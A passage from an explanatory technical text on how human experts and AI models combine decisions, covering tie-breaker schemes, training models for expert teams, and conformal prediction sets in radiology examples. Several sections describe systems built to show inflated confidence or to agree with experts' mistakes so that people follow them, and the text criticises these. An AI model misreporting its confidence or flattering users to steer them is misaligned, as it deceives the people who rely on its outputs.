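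The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four of them the uncertainty interval included zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but more than half of the pooled cases were rearrest predictions. Weighting each dataset equally gives a gain of about 3.4 points. The tree also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. All three losses involved fake hotel reviews, which people detected barely better than chance while the AI was right 87% of the time.

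To explain the results, Berger and colleagues treat advice-taking as a problem in *signal detection*, the study of how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Good advice is the signal and bad advice is the noise. If the person is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_A$, independently, the two accuracies are

$$\text{tree}=p_Hp_A+p_H(1-p_A)\,p_H+(1-p_H)p_A\,p_H,$$

$$\text{advice}=p_Hp_A+p_H(1-p_A)(1-\sigma_{\text{wrong}})+(1-p_H)p_A\,\sigma_{\text{right}}.$$

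The second formula is the switching identity in another form. The model then splits the two switching rates into discrimination, $d'$, and reluctance to take advice, $c$:

$$d'=z(\sigma_{\text{right}})-z(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(\sigma_{\text{right}})+z(\sigma_{\text{wrong}})\big].$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad has a $d'$ of zero, and someone who rejects most advice has a positive $c$. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better.

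Across the datasets, people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. These averages give a $d'$ of about 0.43 for people taking advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers, so tie-breakers were hardly better at separating good AI answers from bad. The main difference is in $c$, which was about 0.63 for advice and −0.31 for tie-breakers. The tree did better largely because its tie-breakers sided with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right.

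Per 1,000 cases, the person and the AI disagreed on about 210 where the AI was right and 130 where it was wrong. The tree resolved about 210 of these disagreements correctly, and advice resolved about 175. But always accepting the AI's answer would also have resolved about 210 correctly. The tree's advantage over advice is therefore weak evidence that calling a second person is worthwhile, at least on average across these tasks.

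### Using the tree on deferred cases

The AI was right in 77% of the cases in these datasets, and a deferring system would pass on cases where it does worse. Subtracting $p_H$ from the tree's accuracy gives its gain over one unaided person:

$$p_H(1-p_H)(2p_A-1).$$

The gain is zero when the model is right half the time. In the worked example, the model is right on half of the 200 deferred films, so the hospital would gain nothing, yet it would need a second radiologist for the 80 films on which the first disagreed with the model.

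The measured results fit this prediction. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong, so the two would be equally accurate overall with an AI that was right on about 53% of cases. The wildlife model was right on 57.7% of deferred images. At that accuracy, the tree would beat advice by only about 1 point and unaided people by about 2, if people behaved as they did in these datasets.

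The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases and advice never did, so the tree used an average of 1.2 to 1.5 people per case, compared with one for advice. The extra labour may be acceptable where two people already judge every case, as is usual in Swedish breast screening. Replacing one of the two routine readings with a model would save time there even with tie-breaks. In a service that automates most films to save radiologists' time, running the tree on every film would remove the saving.

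Berger and colleagues suggest using senior experts as tie-breakers. People in the least accurate third did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the same unaided answers to rank people and to simulate the tree. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, all groups did slightly worse than with AI advice.

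### Who is accountable for a combined answer?

Berger and colleagues argue that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held accountable for a wrong diagnosis. Their tree always returns an answer that at least one person reached without seeing the AI's, but that person may not be the one treating the patient. The hospital must decide in advance whether a tie-breaker who sides with the AI and overrules the first radiologist takes responsibility for the case.

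The Bayesian formula makes accountability harder, because it can return an answer that no person gave. In one example from Kerrigan and colleagues, a person labelled a photograph "dog", the model predicted "bear", and the formula correctly returned "bear" with a probability of 0.74. A radiologist could reasonably refuse to sign a diagnosis produced this way. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that people who cannot see how a system combines the answers may lose trust and autonomy, and eventually stop engaging with the task.

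A hospital could show the radiologist the combined result and ask for a final decision. That would make it clear again who is responsible, but the radiologist would also be seeing advice before deciding again.

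## Training a model for an expert who will see its output

Having the expert answer first and combining answers by formula both leave the model unchanged. A designer can also train the model to suit the expert who will see its predictions. Standard training aims for accuracy on all cases, which is right for a model that decides alone. But an expert who follows some predictions and ignores others benefits only from accuracy on the ones they follow.

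Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of films and follows the model's label only when its confidence is above 90%. Model A is right on 85% of films of every kind, and its confidence is always 85%. The radiologist never follows it, so the team's accuracy is 80%. Model B is right on 99% of one half of the films and 65% of the other half, and its confidence matches its accuracy on each half. The radiologist follows it on the first half and decides alone on the second, so the team's accuracy is 89.5%. Yet Model B alone would be right on 82% of films, 3 points less than Model A.

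The comparison changes with the radiologist's behaviour:

| The radiologist accepts | Team accuracy with Model A | Team accuracy with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 80% | 80% |
| Predictions above 90% confidence | 80% | 89.5% |
| Predictions above 80% confidence | 85% | 89.5% |
| All predictions | 85% | 82% |

Model B is the better choice for a selective radiologist but the worse choice for one with strong automation bias. To train a model for team performance, a designer therefore needs to know how experts decide which predictions to accept.

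### Joint training with recorded answers

Early work on training for the team avoided this question by assuming that the expert never sees a prediction. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a classifier $h$ together with a rejector $r$. Consulting the expert costs $c$, and $u$ is the value of a decision. When the expert's answer $m$ stands as the decision, the objective is to maximise

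$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,u\big(y,h(x)\big)+r(x)\,\big(u(y,m)-c\big)\Big].$$

Unlike fitting a deferral rule to an existing classifier, joint training lets the classifier give up accuracy on cases that the expert will handle. One of the two methods that Wilder and colleagues developed does this by blending the two answers during training. If $q(x)$ is a provisional degree of deferral between 0 and 1, and $p(x)$ is the model's list of probabilities, the training loss is

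$$\ell\big(y,\;q(x)\,m+(1-q(x))\,p(x)\big)+c\,q(x).$$

Suppose the expert is right about a case, and more training would raise the model's probability for the true label from 20% to 70%. The blended probability would rise from 92% to 97% if $q$ is 0.9, but from 28% to 73% if $q$ is 0.1. Training therefore improves the model mostly where the system relies on it.

Wilder and colleagues tested joint training on galaxy photographs labelled by volunteers and on 127 images of lymph nodes that pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. Their other method estimates the value of asking the expert. With the simplest models in that method, joint training cut the total loss from errors and consultations by an average of 39% on the galaxies and 4.5% on the lymph nodes. With larger models, the average gains were about 9% on the galaxies and at most 2% on the lymph nodes. A small model can't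 do well on every case, so it matters more which cases training focuses on. Joint training also helped more when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

In the lymph-node results, joint training shifted the model's errors away from the images that pathologists found hardest. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained model on none. However, the jointly trained model made more errors on images that the pathologists almost always got right. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) later gave the first theoretical analysis of the benefit of training for the expert's weaknesses.

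The experts gave all their recorded answers without seeing the model's predictions. Joint training gives up some of the model's accuracy on deferred films to gain accuracy on the others. That lower accuracy becomes a liability if a hospital displays the model's predictions on deferred films. In the worked example of 200 deferred films, the radiologist was right on 70% and the model on 50%, and a 40% switching rate led to 16 fewer correct answers. If joint training had lowered the model's accuracy on these films to 40%, the same switching rate would have led to 24 fewer. Joint training would have to gain at least eight correct answers on the other 800 films to make up for the difference.

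### An expert who accepts confident predictions

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put the display into the objective. Their expert sees every prediction with its confidence, and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving the case costs $\lambda$ in effort. If the expert is right with probability $a$ when solving, and trusts the model's confidence $p$, the two choices are worth

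$$\text{accept: } (1+\beta)\,p-\beta,\qquad \text{solve: } (1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda.$$

A rational expert accepts the model's prediction when $p\geq a-\lambda/(1+\beta)$. This cut-off is never higher than the expert's own accuracy, so the radiologist in the example, who is 80% accurate but requires 90% confidence, is more cautious than a rational expert would be.

Training then maximises the average over cases of

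$$\psi(x,y)=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,p_y(x)-\beta & \text{if the expert accepts}\\ (1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{if the expert solves,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label. The second line doesn't depend on the model, so accuracy there has no value.

The experiments used this formula for the expert's behaviour instead of human participants. The main experiment assumed an expert who is always right, with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each of four real datasets, which covered loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Average $\psi$ rose in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but the payoff from the team's actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight. For hospital deaths, for example, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765 with the simpler model. The payoff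 did improve on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea.

The researchers describe this as a mismatch between the training loss and the measure of success. An exhaustive search on simplified data showed that poor optimisation was not the only cause. Part of the mismatch comes from the formula. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a group of cases. Accepting its predictions there is worth $0.8-0.2=0.6$, more than the 0.5 from solving. If the model assigns 80% probability to each prediction, $p_y$ is 0.8 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, so $\psi$ averages 0.36. If it assigns 100% instead, $\psi$ averages 0.6. The formula therefore undervalues calibrated predictions of moderate confidence and favours overconfident ones.

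This could explain the result for credit risk, where training produced a model that was always uncertain. The expert would then solve every case and get a payoff of 0.5, less than the 0.575 achieved by the ordinary model. Exaggeration does not harm an expert who only accepts the prediction or solves the case, as long as the prediction stays on the correct side of the cut-off, but it would mislead an expert who weighs the reported confidence against other evidence.

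Bansal, Nushi and colleagues also warn that their acceptance rule could be dangerous in practice. An expert who accepts every confident prediction without further thought will not catch failures that nobody anticipated.

### Learning when experts accept advice

Real people don't follow a sharp cut-off. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 crowdworkers to predict whether share prices would rise after reading short company reports. The participants answered, saw an AI prediction with a randomly assigned accuracy claim, and answered again. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer at these rates:

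| Participant's confidence | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |

Confident people switched less, as a threshold model would predict. But they still switched fairly often, and unsure people kept their own answer more than half the time.

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, nonetheless built a useful training method on a threshold. They assumed that people keep their own answer when their confidence $C$ is above a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise take the model's. If designers knew $\tau$, they could train the model only on cases where it would be used. Since thresholds differ between people, the method gives each training case a weight equal to the chance that the expert will take the model's answer:

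$$w=P(\tau\geq C).$$

If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $w=1-C$. A film on which radiologists are 95% confident gets a weight of 0.05, and one on which they are 60% confident gets 0.40. In randomised experiments, people made significantly better decisions with models trained this way. This is the best evidence that training for the team can work, because the participants did not have to follow the threshold rule.

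A weight of this kind affects training only. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also use acceptance to decide whether to show a prediction at all. In their system, the expert first gives an answer $m$ and a confidence. A *discretion model*, fitted to the expert's past responses, then estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the expert would accept a contradicting prediction $\hat y$, given both parties' confidence. The expected loss from a prediction is

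$$L=\hat p\,V(y,\hat y)+(1-\hat p)\,V(y,m)+k\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y\neq m],$$

where $V$ is the loss from a decision and $k$ is the cost of the time an expert spends on a disagreement. The system withholds the prediction if showing it would not reduce this loss.

With two labels and equal error costs, the rule simplifies. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the model is right. A contradicting prediction is worth showing when

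$$\hat p\,(2p-1)>k.$$

Suppose a radiologist reads a film as clear, the model gives an 80% probability of pneumothorax, and $k$ is 0.1. If the radiologist would accept the prediction half the time, the left side is 0.30 and the system shows the prediction. If that rate were only 15%, the left side would be 0.09 and the system wouldn't show the prediction, even though the model is probably right.

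The rule has a weakness when the expert has information the model lacks, because Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang estimate $p$ from the case alone, ignoring the expert's answer. If this radiologist has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and errs independently of the model, the answer "clear" should lower the probability of pneumothorax from 80% to 50%. Contradicting the radiologist would then have no expected benefit.

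The researchers tested their system with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and staff departures. One simulated doctor was right about heart disease for 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident in every case. Although most patients were men, 65% of the system's advice that contradicted this doctor was about women. The system had also been trained to favour advice confident enough to persuade the doctor. The doctor accepted its advice about women nearly twice as often as that of a model trained only for accuracy.

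In another simulation, a missed case of heart disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. The system corrected 70% of the doctor's missed cases, compared with 26% for the ordinary model. It also caused so many false alarms that total errors rose by 17.6%, which was still worthwhile under that weighting. But when its advice contradicted the doctor, it was right only 35% of the time, while the average confidence displayed was 87%. The displayed figure was a rule's accuracy on all the cases it covered, and advice is less accurate when a good doctor disagrees with it. A real doctor would need the lower figure to judge the advice properly.

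When the researchers added errors to the discretion model, the system's benefit shrank, but the system still avoided most of the harm that advice could do. They recommend testing such a system on cases where mistakes have no consequences before using it. This testing would matter even more with real experts, whose behaviour might not fit any simulated pattern.

### Agreeing with experts or correcting them

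Acceptance may also depend, as noted earlier, on how often the model has agreed with the expert's confident answers. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, built this into a model of the expert. When confident, their expert ignores the prediction. When unsure, the expert follows it with probability $R$, which equals the share of confident cases on which the model agrees with the expert. The expert's accuracy on unsure cases is then

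$$R\times\text{model accuracy}+(1-R)\times\text{unaided accuracy}.$$

Suppose an expert is right on 60% of the cases they are unsure about, and follows a model on those cases as often as it matches their confident answers. One model is right on 85% of the unsure cases but matches only 60% of the confident answers, so the expert's accuracy on unsure cases rises to $0.6\times85+0.4\times60=75\%$. Another model is right on 80% of the unsure cases and matches 90% of the confident answers, which raises the expert's accuracy to 78%. The second model helps more, despite being less accurate on the unsure cases, because the expert follows it more often.

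This rewards a model for repeating the expert's mistakes. If 10% of the expert's confident answers are wrong, a model that corrects all of them can reach an $R$ of only 0.9. A model that copies them reaches 1, and if it is 80% accurate on the unsure cases, it raises the expert's accuracy there from 78% to 80%. Copying the mistakes does no harm in this theory, because it assumes that a confident expert would have ignored the corrections. In the share-price experiment, however, confident participants accepted 23% of contradicting predictions. With people like them, a model that never contradicts a confident expert misses chances to correct mistakes. Its agreement may also make a wrong diagnosis look confirmed.

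Amin, Yin and Khanna argue that a single model has to compromise between agreement and correction, and they propose using two. They train an *aligned* model to imitate the expert on confident cases and a *complementary* model to be right on unsure ones. The system can't easily observe how confident the expert is, so it shows the prediction of whichever model is more confident. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, they prove that a pair of models assigned to the correct cases reduces the combined loss, compared with the best single model, by at least

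$$\tfrac12\,(2a-1)\,\mu\,s(1-s)\,D^2.$$

Here $a$ is the expert's accuracy on confident cases, $s$ is the share of cases where the expert is confident, $\mu$ measures how sharply the losses curve, and $D$ is the distance between the two models' parameters. The guaranteed gain is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common and need very different models. The combined loss counts disagreement with confident experts as well as errors, so the bound does not guarantee better final decisions.

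Their main test used photographs of five kinds of object and five breeds of dog. People usually recognise the objects but confuse the breeds. The researchers simulated the human answers and confidence using a pilot study with 4,644 human labels, then applied their acceptance model to get the team's decisions. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without AI.

| Training | Model alone | Simulated team |
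|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, more confident one shown | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The results for the single model trained for the team support the idea that a less accurate model can be a better teammate. It was about 5 points less accurate than the standard model but improved the team's accuracy by 1.8 points. The result for two models is harder to interpret because the most accurate system was also the best teammate, so the team's gain may have come more from better predictions than from greater trust. The pair was far more accurate than any single model, partly because the researchers stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy. The pair would also have done 7.5 points better without the people.

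The test also used the same acceptance model as the training, so it shows what would happen if people behaved as the theory assumes, but not whether they do. An experiment with real people would need to test whether agreement on confident cases makes them follow the model more on unsure ones, and whether it also makes them overlook their own errors.

### Displaying more confidence than the model has

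If experts give a model too little weight, a designer could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this on live participants in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first collected nearly 8,000 answers from people who judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and incomes before and after seeing advice. People changed their answer or their confidence about half the time. They then trained one network on these data to predict whether a person would respond to the advice, and another to predict by how much.

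They then searched for the display that would lead to the best final answers, according to these networks. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original advice, the displayed probability is

$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\gamma|A|+\delta)\big]}.$$

The recommended label stays the same. With $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0$, the expert sees the model's actual confidence. With $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=1$, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and even one near 50% appears as at least 73%. A larger $\gamma$ offsets the underweighting that the log-odds model describes. For an expert who gives the model's evidence half its proper weight, $\gamma=2$ would display 80% as 94%.

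The networks predicted that the altered display would raise final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers then tested it with 50 new US participants on each of the four tasks, showing some the honest display and others the altered one. Accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. Among 100 people in the UK, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

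These tasks favoured exaggerating the model's confidence because the advice was more accurate than the participants. People working alone were right about 64% of the paintings, for example, while the advice was right about 90% of them. Pushing people towards the advice will usually help when the advice is better. On deferred cases, where the expert is usually more accurate than the model, the same method might understate the model's confidence instead. In the extreme case, $\gamma=\delta=0$, every prediction appears as 50%, which amounts to withholding it.

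A more basic objection is that the displayed probability is false. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that it can mislead users and say that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They present it as evidence that designers should take human behaviour into account. In medicine, an inflated probability could do harm even when it leads to the correct label, because a doctor may use it to decide whether an invasive test is justified, or repeat it to the patient. The doctor would also be accountable for a decision based on a probability that the designers knew to be wrong.

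The benefit might not last either. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. In the coloured-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, people who did get feedback largely corrected for an overconfident AI within 50 trials. If a designer responded by exaggerating more, experts would learn to distrust the scores further. Experts who had learned to discount one system's scores might also discount unexaggerated scores from another.

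Takayanagi and colleagues suggest changing the expert's confidence instead of the model's. They estimate from the differences in switching rates that perfect control of people's confidence could improve reliance on the AI by nearly 50%, but they did not test any way of controlling it. They propose rewording the case information to sound more positive or negative, because people's confidence varied with the tone of the company reports. This would avoid misreporting the model's score, but it would still influence experts without their knowledge.

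### Experts who learn from the system

Training for an expert's current behaviour can also prevent that behaviour from improving. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study this mathematically for an algorithm that chooses which test results a doctor will use. In their example, three tests should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the diagnosis, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared true weights of the unused tests and the squared mistakes in the weights of those used:

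| Tests used | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.0900 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once. For one patient, the algorithm should hide the most informative test because the doctor misreads it badly. Over three patients, using all three tests gives a lower total error, 0.2525 compared with 0.2725. If the algorithm always hides the first test, the doctor never learns to use it. Slower learning would increase the error from early patients, so the best choice depends on how quickly the doctor learns and how much future patients count.

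The same problem could arise with a model trained to suit experts who distrust it. If it avoids contradicting them, they get fewer chances to find out that it was right. Retraining on their later answers would then appear to confirm that they don't accept corrections.

An honest alternative is to tell experts where the model succeeds and fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports experiments in three domains with 225 participants, some of whom read descriptions of how the model performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could significantly improve the team's performance by helping people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. For the X-ray service, a useful description might be that the model is right on only half of the films it defers.

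## Restricting the expert's choice with conformal prediction sets

An expert who sees a model's prediction has to decide whether to follow it, however well the designer trained or described the model. The designer can take over part of that decision by replacing the single prediction with a short list of possible answers and requiring the expert to choose from it. The list is usually a *conformal prediction set*, which contains the true label with an average probability, called its *coverage*, that the designer chooses in advance.

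### How to build a prediction set

Suppose a film shows a shadow that could be pneumonia, fluid around the lung, a partly collapsed lung or a tumour. A model gives these diagnoses probabilities of 55%, 30%, 12% and 3%. To turn such probabilities into sets with 90% coverage, a hospital can use *split conformal prediction*, which has three steps:

1. Take 99 films with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. Score each film as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
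2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new film, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have, and list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.90, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. For the film above, that means pneumonia, fluid and collapse, but not tumour. On a clearer film, where the model gives pneumonia 97%, the list contains only pneumonia.

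In general, with $n$ held-out cases and a target error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off $q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. If $\hat p_y(x)$ is the model's probability for label $y$, the set is

$$C(x)=\{y:\;1-\hat p_y(x)\leq q\}.$$

The extra 1 in $n+1$ stands for the new film. The score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis.

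### What the guarantee covers

The argument about places gives the guarantee

$$1-\alpha\;\leq\;P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\;\leq\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, although a poor model produces longer lists. It does require the old and new films to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner or a change in the mix of patients can break this condition.

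The probability is an average over new films and over the possible choices of held-out films. The cut-off from any one group of 99 may have a true coverage somewhat above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 held-out films, the standard deviation would be about 1 point.

The guarantee also holds only on average across films. Coverage could be 95% on the easiest four-fifths of films and 70% on the rest, and still average 90%. If the hospital sets the cut-off using all its films but shows sets only on those the system defers, which are mostly hard, coverage on the deferred films could be close to 70%. The hospital should therefore set the cut-off using held-out films that the system defers.

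### Requiring the expert to choose from the set

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a system in which the expert must pick a label from the conformal prediction set. The designer rather than the expert therefore decides how far to rely on the model. Raising the cut-off makes the sets larger, which takes the expert from having little choice to being almost free.

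An expert who must choose from the set can be right only if the set contains the true label. Accuracy is therefore

$$P\big(M(C)=Y\big)=P(Y\in C)\times P\big(M(C)=Y\mid Y\in C\big),$$

or coverage times the expert's success when the true label is in the set. If coverage is 95% and the expert then succeeds 85% of the time, accuracy is $0.95\times0.85=80.75\%$. For an expert who is right 75% of the time alone, that is a gain of almost 6 points.

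Shorter lists lower coverage but usually make the choice easier. Some invented figures for the same expert show why a middle setting can be best:

| Coverage | Success when the set contains the true label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (every label listed) | 75% | 75.0% |
| 99% | 78% | 77.2% |
| 95% | 85% | 80.75% |
| 85% | 92% | 78.2% |

How much the expert gains depends on how well they choose within the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes. An expert who always recognises the true label when it is listed has an accuracy equal to the coverage. With two-label sets and 95% coverage, an expert who picks from the list at random would get 47.5% right.

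Restricted choice includes ordinary deferral as a special case. A set with one label automates the decision, and a set with every label leaves it to the expert, as in deferral without display. When there are only two labels, as in the pneumothorax service, these are almost the only possible sets. The system then amounts to a reject option with a confidence threshold, so restricting the choice offers something new only when there are three or more labels.

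Restricting the expert's choice does not remove automation bias in the broad sense, because the expert must err along with the model whenever the set omits the true label. The designer at least knows how often this will happen on average, which they would not know if experts saw a prediction and were free to follow or ignore it.

### Searching for the best set size

With $n$ held-out cases, there are only $n$ possible cut-offs, so a computer can try them all. Coverage at each cut-off is easy to measure on cases with known labels. How often the expert picks the correct label from a set is harder to estimate, because records of unaided answers show only how the expert chooses among all the labels.

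Straitouri and colleagues filled this gap with a standard model of choice. Let $c_{y'y}$ be the share of cases with true label $y$ on which the unaided expert answers $y'$. If the set contains $y$, the model predicts that the expert will succeed with probability

$$\frac{c_{yy}}{\sum_{y'\in C}c_{y'y}}.$$

Suppose that when a patient has pneumonia, a radiologist answers pneumonia 60% of the time, fluid 25%, collapse 10% and tumour 5%. If the prediction set contains pneumonia and fluid, the radiologist's predicted success is $60/85=71\%$. If it contains pneumonia and collapse, predicted success is $60/70=86\%$, because the set excludes fluid, the diagnosis that the radiologist most often confuses with pneumonia.

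The formula assumes that removing one label does not change the expert's relative preference between the others. This could easily be false. For example, "fluid" might be the radiologist's second choice on the very films they would have wrongly labelled "tumour". Without "tumour" as an option, they would then answer "fluid" on those films instead of spreading their answers proportionally over the remaining labels.

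Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs with ten possible labels. People working alone were right 94.7% of the time, and the best of three classifiers was right 96.4% of the time. The system with that classifier reached 99.0%, compared with 98.0% for lists of fixed length. But the researchers simulated the experts who used the system, and they did so with the same choice model they had used to find the cut-off.

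They also tried simulated experts who broke the assumption. In the worst version, narrowing the list made no difference to success unless only one label remained. The system still improved accuracy on the photographs because many of its sets contained only the correct label, so in those cases the classifier alone in effect determined the answer.

### Learning the cut-off from people's answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, replaced the choice model with answers from people using the sets. Their method is a *bandit algorithm*, which tries several options and gradually favors those that work best. Each option is a cut-off, and a cut-off works if the person finds the true label.

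Testing every cut-off separately would take many answers. The researchers needed fewer because they assumed *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that a person who finds the true label in a long list would also have found it in any shorter list that still contained it. Suppose a radiologist correctly picks pneumonia from a list of pneumonia, fluid and collapse. The algorithm infers that the radiologist would also have been right with just pneumonia and fluid, and certainly wrong with any list that omitted pneumonia. Had the radiologist answered wrongly from the original list, the algorithm would have inferred a wrong answer from every longer list too.

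The algorithm tests the middle cut-off first and learns about at least half of the cut-offs from one answer. On the next case, it tests the middle of the remaining ones. With 120 possible cut-offs, it learns something about each from about seven answers, instead of the 120 an ordinary bandit algorithm would need. It discards a cut-off once another is clearly better.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because a person can judge an image for the first time only once. But it implies that people should be more accurate on average with shorter lists that contain the correct answer, and this held in the researchers' data except on very easy images. When they scrambled the data to violate the assumption on every image, a version of the algorithm still found a cut-off at which accuracy was only 3.8% below the best.

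The data came from 2,751 crowdworkers, who made 194,407 judgments about 1,200 distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. The researchers collected answers for every set the system could produce, so they could test different algorithms on the same data. Unaided, the crowdworkers were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The cut-offs learned from people's answers gave better results than the cut-off from the earlier choice model.

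### Required or optional sets

The same study compared the strict rule with a lenient version, which added the option "Other" so that participants could choose a label outside the set. Participants were more accurate under the strict rule at every competitive cut-off, even though the lenient version let them correct the model when the set omitted the true label.

A short calculation shows why freedom to leave the set can be costly. Let $\rho$ be how often an expert finds the true label when the set omits it, and let $\kappa$ be how much the freedom lowers the expert's success when the set contains it. Making the set optional changes accuracy by

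$$(1-\text{coverage})\,\rho-\text{coverage}\times\kappa.$$

At 95% coverage, an expert who finds 40% of the omitted labels gains only 2 points, and a drop of just over 2 points in success on the other cases cancels this gain. If coverage on hard cases is 70%, the same expert gains 12 points, and success on the other cases would have to fall by more than 17 points to cancel that. The argument for a strict rule is therefore weakest where coverage is low, as it may be on the cases that a system defers.

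Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by noting that participants in the lenient version found the true label outside the set less often than they failed to choose it when it was in the set. This comparison is not conclusive, because some of those failures were wrong choices within the set, which people can also make under the strict rule. The direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence.

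The result may not apply to experts with information that the model lacks. The crowdworkers saw only the photograph, and the classifier was better at identifying it. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just had chest surgery has a much better reason than the crowdworkers did to reject every option on the list. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch off such a system in extreme circumstances, but if experts did so often, the strict rule would in effect become the lenient one.

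Restricting people's choices has also worked in a task with a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a forest firefighting game, choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI agent rated the squares, and players could choose only those rated close to the best. With the best setting for this limit, they scored about 30% better than unaided players and 2.3% better than the agent. Most of the improvement over unaided play came from following the agent more closely, though the players did add something to its choices. The main experiment had no group that could ignore the restriction.

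*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) applies the strict rule to several experts and chooses which experts' answers to combine for each case.

### Counterfactual harm

A restricted expert can be more accurate on average and still lose some cases that they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this *counterfactual harm*. In the notation used here, its average is

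$$H=P\big(M(\varnothing)=Y\ \text{ and }\ M(C)\neq Y\big),$$

the share of cases on which the expert would have been right without the system but is wrong with it.

If the expert with 75% accuracy alone and 80.75% with the sets judges 10,000 cases, the sets omit the true label in 500. If the expert would have got 300 of these right alone, the system forces 300 new errors. It must also correct 875 errors the expert would have made alone, because $7{,}500-300+875=8{,}075$. An accuracy figure shows only the net gain of 575, not the 300 patients who would have been better off without the system.

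Under counterfactual monotonicity, these forced errors are the only harm. A hospital could then calculate the harm before anyone uses the system, by counting the cases in which the expert's unaided answer was right but the set would have omitted it. In the example, the harm $H$ is 3%.

If only the weaker, testable assumption holds, that shorter lists help on average, some experts might also do worse with a list that contains the truth. The harm could then be as high as the forced errors plus every case in which the list contains the truth and the expert was wrong without the list. This adds 2,300 cases in the example, so we could conclude only that $H$ lies between 3% and 26%. The researchers also often found a wide gap between the two limits in their experiments.

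To keep harm below a chosen limit, they extended the conformal method. With $n$ calibration cases, the designer uses the lowest cut-off for which

$$\frac{\text{number of forced errors}+1}{n+1}\leq\text{limit},$$

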